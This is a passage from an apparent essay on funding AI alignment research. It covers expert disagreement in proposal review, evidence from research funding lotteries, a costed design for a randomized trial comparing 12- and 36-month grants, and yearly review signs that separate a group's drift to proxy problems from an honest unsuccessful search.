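Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. More careful reading wouldn't settle most disagreements of these last two kinds.

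The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of Baig and colleagues' forum post objected that this wasn't enough time to form a considered opinion. A real panel could do better with more time, but its task would also be harder, because it would be judging plans for several years of theory, while the TASTE proposals were for short experiments. No one carried out the projects, so the study doesn't show whether the proposals that researchers preferred would have led to better research.

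AI models don't yet offer a way around this. The best one, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, but only 48% of the time when it used little reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, the best model beat human experts at choosing experiments for a fixed research problem.

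If the low agreement means experts can't reliably rank the proposals near the funding line, a funder should lose little quality by choosing among those at random, and random choice makes a fair test possible.

### What funding lotteries have shown

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, ran a scheme called "Experiment!" that gave grants of up to €120,000 to risky projects in the natural, technical and life sciences. In 2017 it added a lottery. Staff first cut each round's applications to between 80 and 120, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every application the jury thought worth funding, including those already chosen, into a lottery drum and drew the same number as the jury had chosen.

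According to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, 60% of the projects in both the jury's group and the lottery's led to publications, and the groups did not differ in the number of patent applications. But the groups were small. If each had 80 projects, from four rounds of 20, their true publication rates could still differ by about 15 percentage points. Publication is also a poor test of risky research, since a safe project can easily produce a paper.

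The lottery was popular with the people it funded. In a survey of grantees, 84% said that such procedures encourage risky applications, though most also wanted a jury to check quality first. DORA (2025), an initiative to improve how institutions judge research, says that some jury members had doubts at first but all came to favour the process, and that the foundation reported no complaints from applicants. One of the foundation's evaluators told Knoke that universities accepted the winners as equals mainly because the foundation was well known. A small alignment funder couldn't rely on its name in this way, so its fellows might need to show employers the outside specialists' reviews.

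The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, uses a lottery to award its £10,000 small grants. Reviewers decide only whether an application is good enough to fund, and the lottery chooses among those that are. By 2025, more than 2,000 applications had reached the draw, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants had also risen by about 70%. The academy extended the trial from three years to six, partly because the grants last up to two years and it was too early to see their results.

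Few funders can enroll enough researchers for a study that quickly. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013, but it decided only three to eleven grants a year that way, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared the lottery's winners and losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

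None of these lotteries varied the length of the grant, but they show that scientists will accept random selection. An alignment funder could therefore assign grant lengths at random to test their effect directly.

### A test of two grant lengths

The funder would first sort applications into those it clearly wants, those it would refuse and a grey zone between them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2022), a Danish funder, planned its own trial this way, with a lottery only in the grey zone. It also had its committees make ordinary yes-or-no decisions on the same applications to compare the two methods.

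In the alignment test, the funder would offer a grant to everyone in the grey zone, and the draw would decide its length. Half would get 36 months, and the rest would get 12 months and could apply for renewal in the usual way. Both groups would receive the same money per month and have the same freedom to change methods. The short grants wouldn't be unfair, since most applicants can get about a year now.

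Each researcher would write the one-page question before the draw. At month 24, specialists who didn't know how long anyone's grant was would judge whether the researcher was still working on that question. The funder would have to include people whose short grants had ended, because losing them is one of the effects it wants to measure.

Myers and Tham found that longer hypothetical grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. The funder should therefore hold separate draws for people with secure jobs, people facing a tenure decision and people who depend entirely on grants. Otherwise one group could get most of the long awards by chance.

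Suppose 30% of researchers on short grants and 60% of those on long ones are still working on their original question after two years. The same formula gives 42 people in each group. But this assumes that the specialists always judge correctly, which TASTE gives reason to doubt. If they misjudge one case in ten, the rates they record become 34% and 58%, and the study needs 67 people in each group. One in ten seems a reasonable guess, because it should be easier to tell whether two questions are the same than which of two proposals is better.

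The table uses the MATS extension rate of $188,000 a year. It assumes that the funder renews half of the short grants each year, so they last an average of 1.75 years out of three.

| Difference the test has to detect | People in each group | Cost of all the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Important results: 10% against 20% | 200 | $179 million |
| Still on the original question: 30% against 60%, with no errors by reviewers | 42 | $38 million |
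| The same, with one reviewer error in ten | 67 | $60 million |
| The same, with two errors in ten | 120 | $107 million |
| Still on the original question: 30% against 40%, with no errors | 356 | $318 million |

The $60 million version is the most realistic. It needs 134 people in the grey zone, equal to about one in six of the more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round. A small funder would need partners or several rounds.

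Most of that money would pay for research that the funder might well have supported anyway. The test costs much less. If two specialists spend two days on each researcher at $1,500 a day, their time costs about $800,000. A coordinator at an assumed $150,000 a year for four years adds $600,000. Together, these costs are a little over 2% of the grants.

This test could miss a small effect. The survey by Myers and Tham found changes of only a few percentage points, and the last row of the table shows that even a ten-point difference would be too expensive to detect. Finding no difference would mean only that long grants probably don't have a large effect. The results would also apply best to people near the funding line, so the test couldn't show what three years would do for an exceptional applicant whom every panel wants.

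Even the two-year comparison would come too late if the fastest AI forecasts are right. A quicker study could use funding rounds that are already over. For example, AISI could compare the 60 projects it funded with the 60 that came closest to winning, checking each against the questions in its original application. One day of a specialist's time per project would cost $180,000 in total. The comparison wouldn't be randomized or isolate the effect of a grant's length, but it could show within months how many people gave up their question when they didn't get the money.

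### Telling drift from an honest search

A funder with only one protected group can't run a controlled trial. At a yearly review, the funder can look for signs that the group has drifted to a proxy problem, or that the group is still searching honestly without success.

| What to look at | Signs of drift | Signs of an honest search |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The group could answer its current question and learn nothing about the original one | The question is the same, or narrower with a written account of what it leaves out |
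| Simplifying assumptions | Assumptions made "for now" are still there, and nobody is working on them | The group has tried to remove at least one and can say what went wrong |
| Failed approaches | The list is short, or contains only ideas that nobody expected to work | The list includes ideas that specialists had thought promising, with reasons others can check |
| Output | Papers appear regularly, mostly as variations on one method | There are few papers, but some new counterexamples, definitions or methods |
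| Changes of direction | They follow what is popular or easy to publish | They follow a failure that the group can describe |
| Stopping | Nobody can say what result would make them give up | The group can name such a result and is looking for it |

No study seems to have tested how well these signs work, and each can mislead. For example, ARC's narrower question and its 2026 result on untrained networks could look like drift. But a group that had drifted would probably describe that result as the goal, while ARC says that explaining trained networks is the riskier part still to come. Paul Christiano has also said how soon he expects to find out if the agenda fails.

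The number of papers is the easiest sign to misread, because a group that has drifted from its original question looks more successful than one still working on it. A reviewer who sees six papers in two years will be inclined to move on to the next grant. It would be better to pick one paper and ask the group to explain, without preparation, which part of the original question that paper helps to answer.

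The group's staff will often notice drift first. A reviewer can privately ask each of two junior members what question the group is trying to answer. If they give different questions, or describe the latest paper instead, the reviewer should look more closely.

If both specialists independently conclude that the group has left its question, the funder can give the group three months to return to it or to argue in writing that the new question matters more. This doesn't break a promise to tolerate failure, as long as the original agreement made clear that the protection covered work on that question. A group still working on its question should keep its funding to the end of the term, even if it has no results. At renewal, the funder can ask whether the failures have made any remaining approach look more promising than it did three years earlier. If they haven't, the funder can reasonably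 decline to renew and pay for the phase-down.
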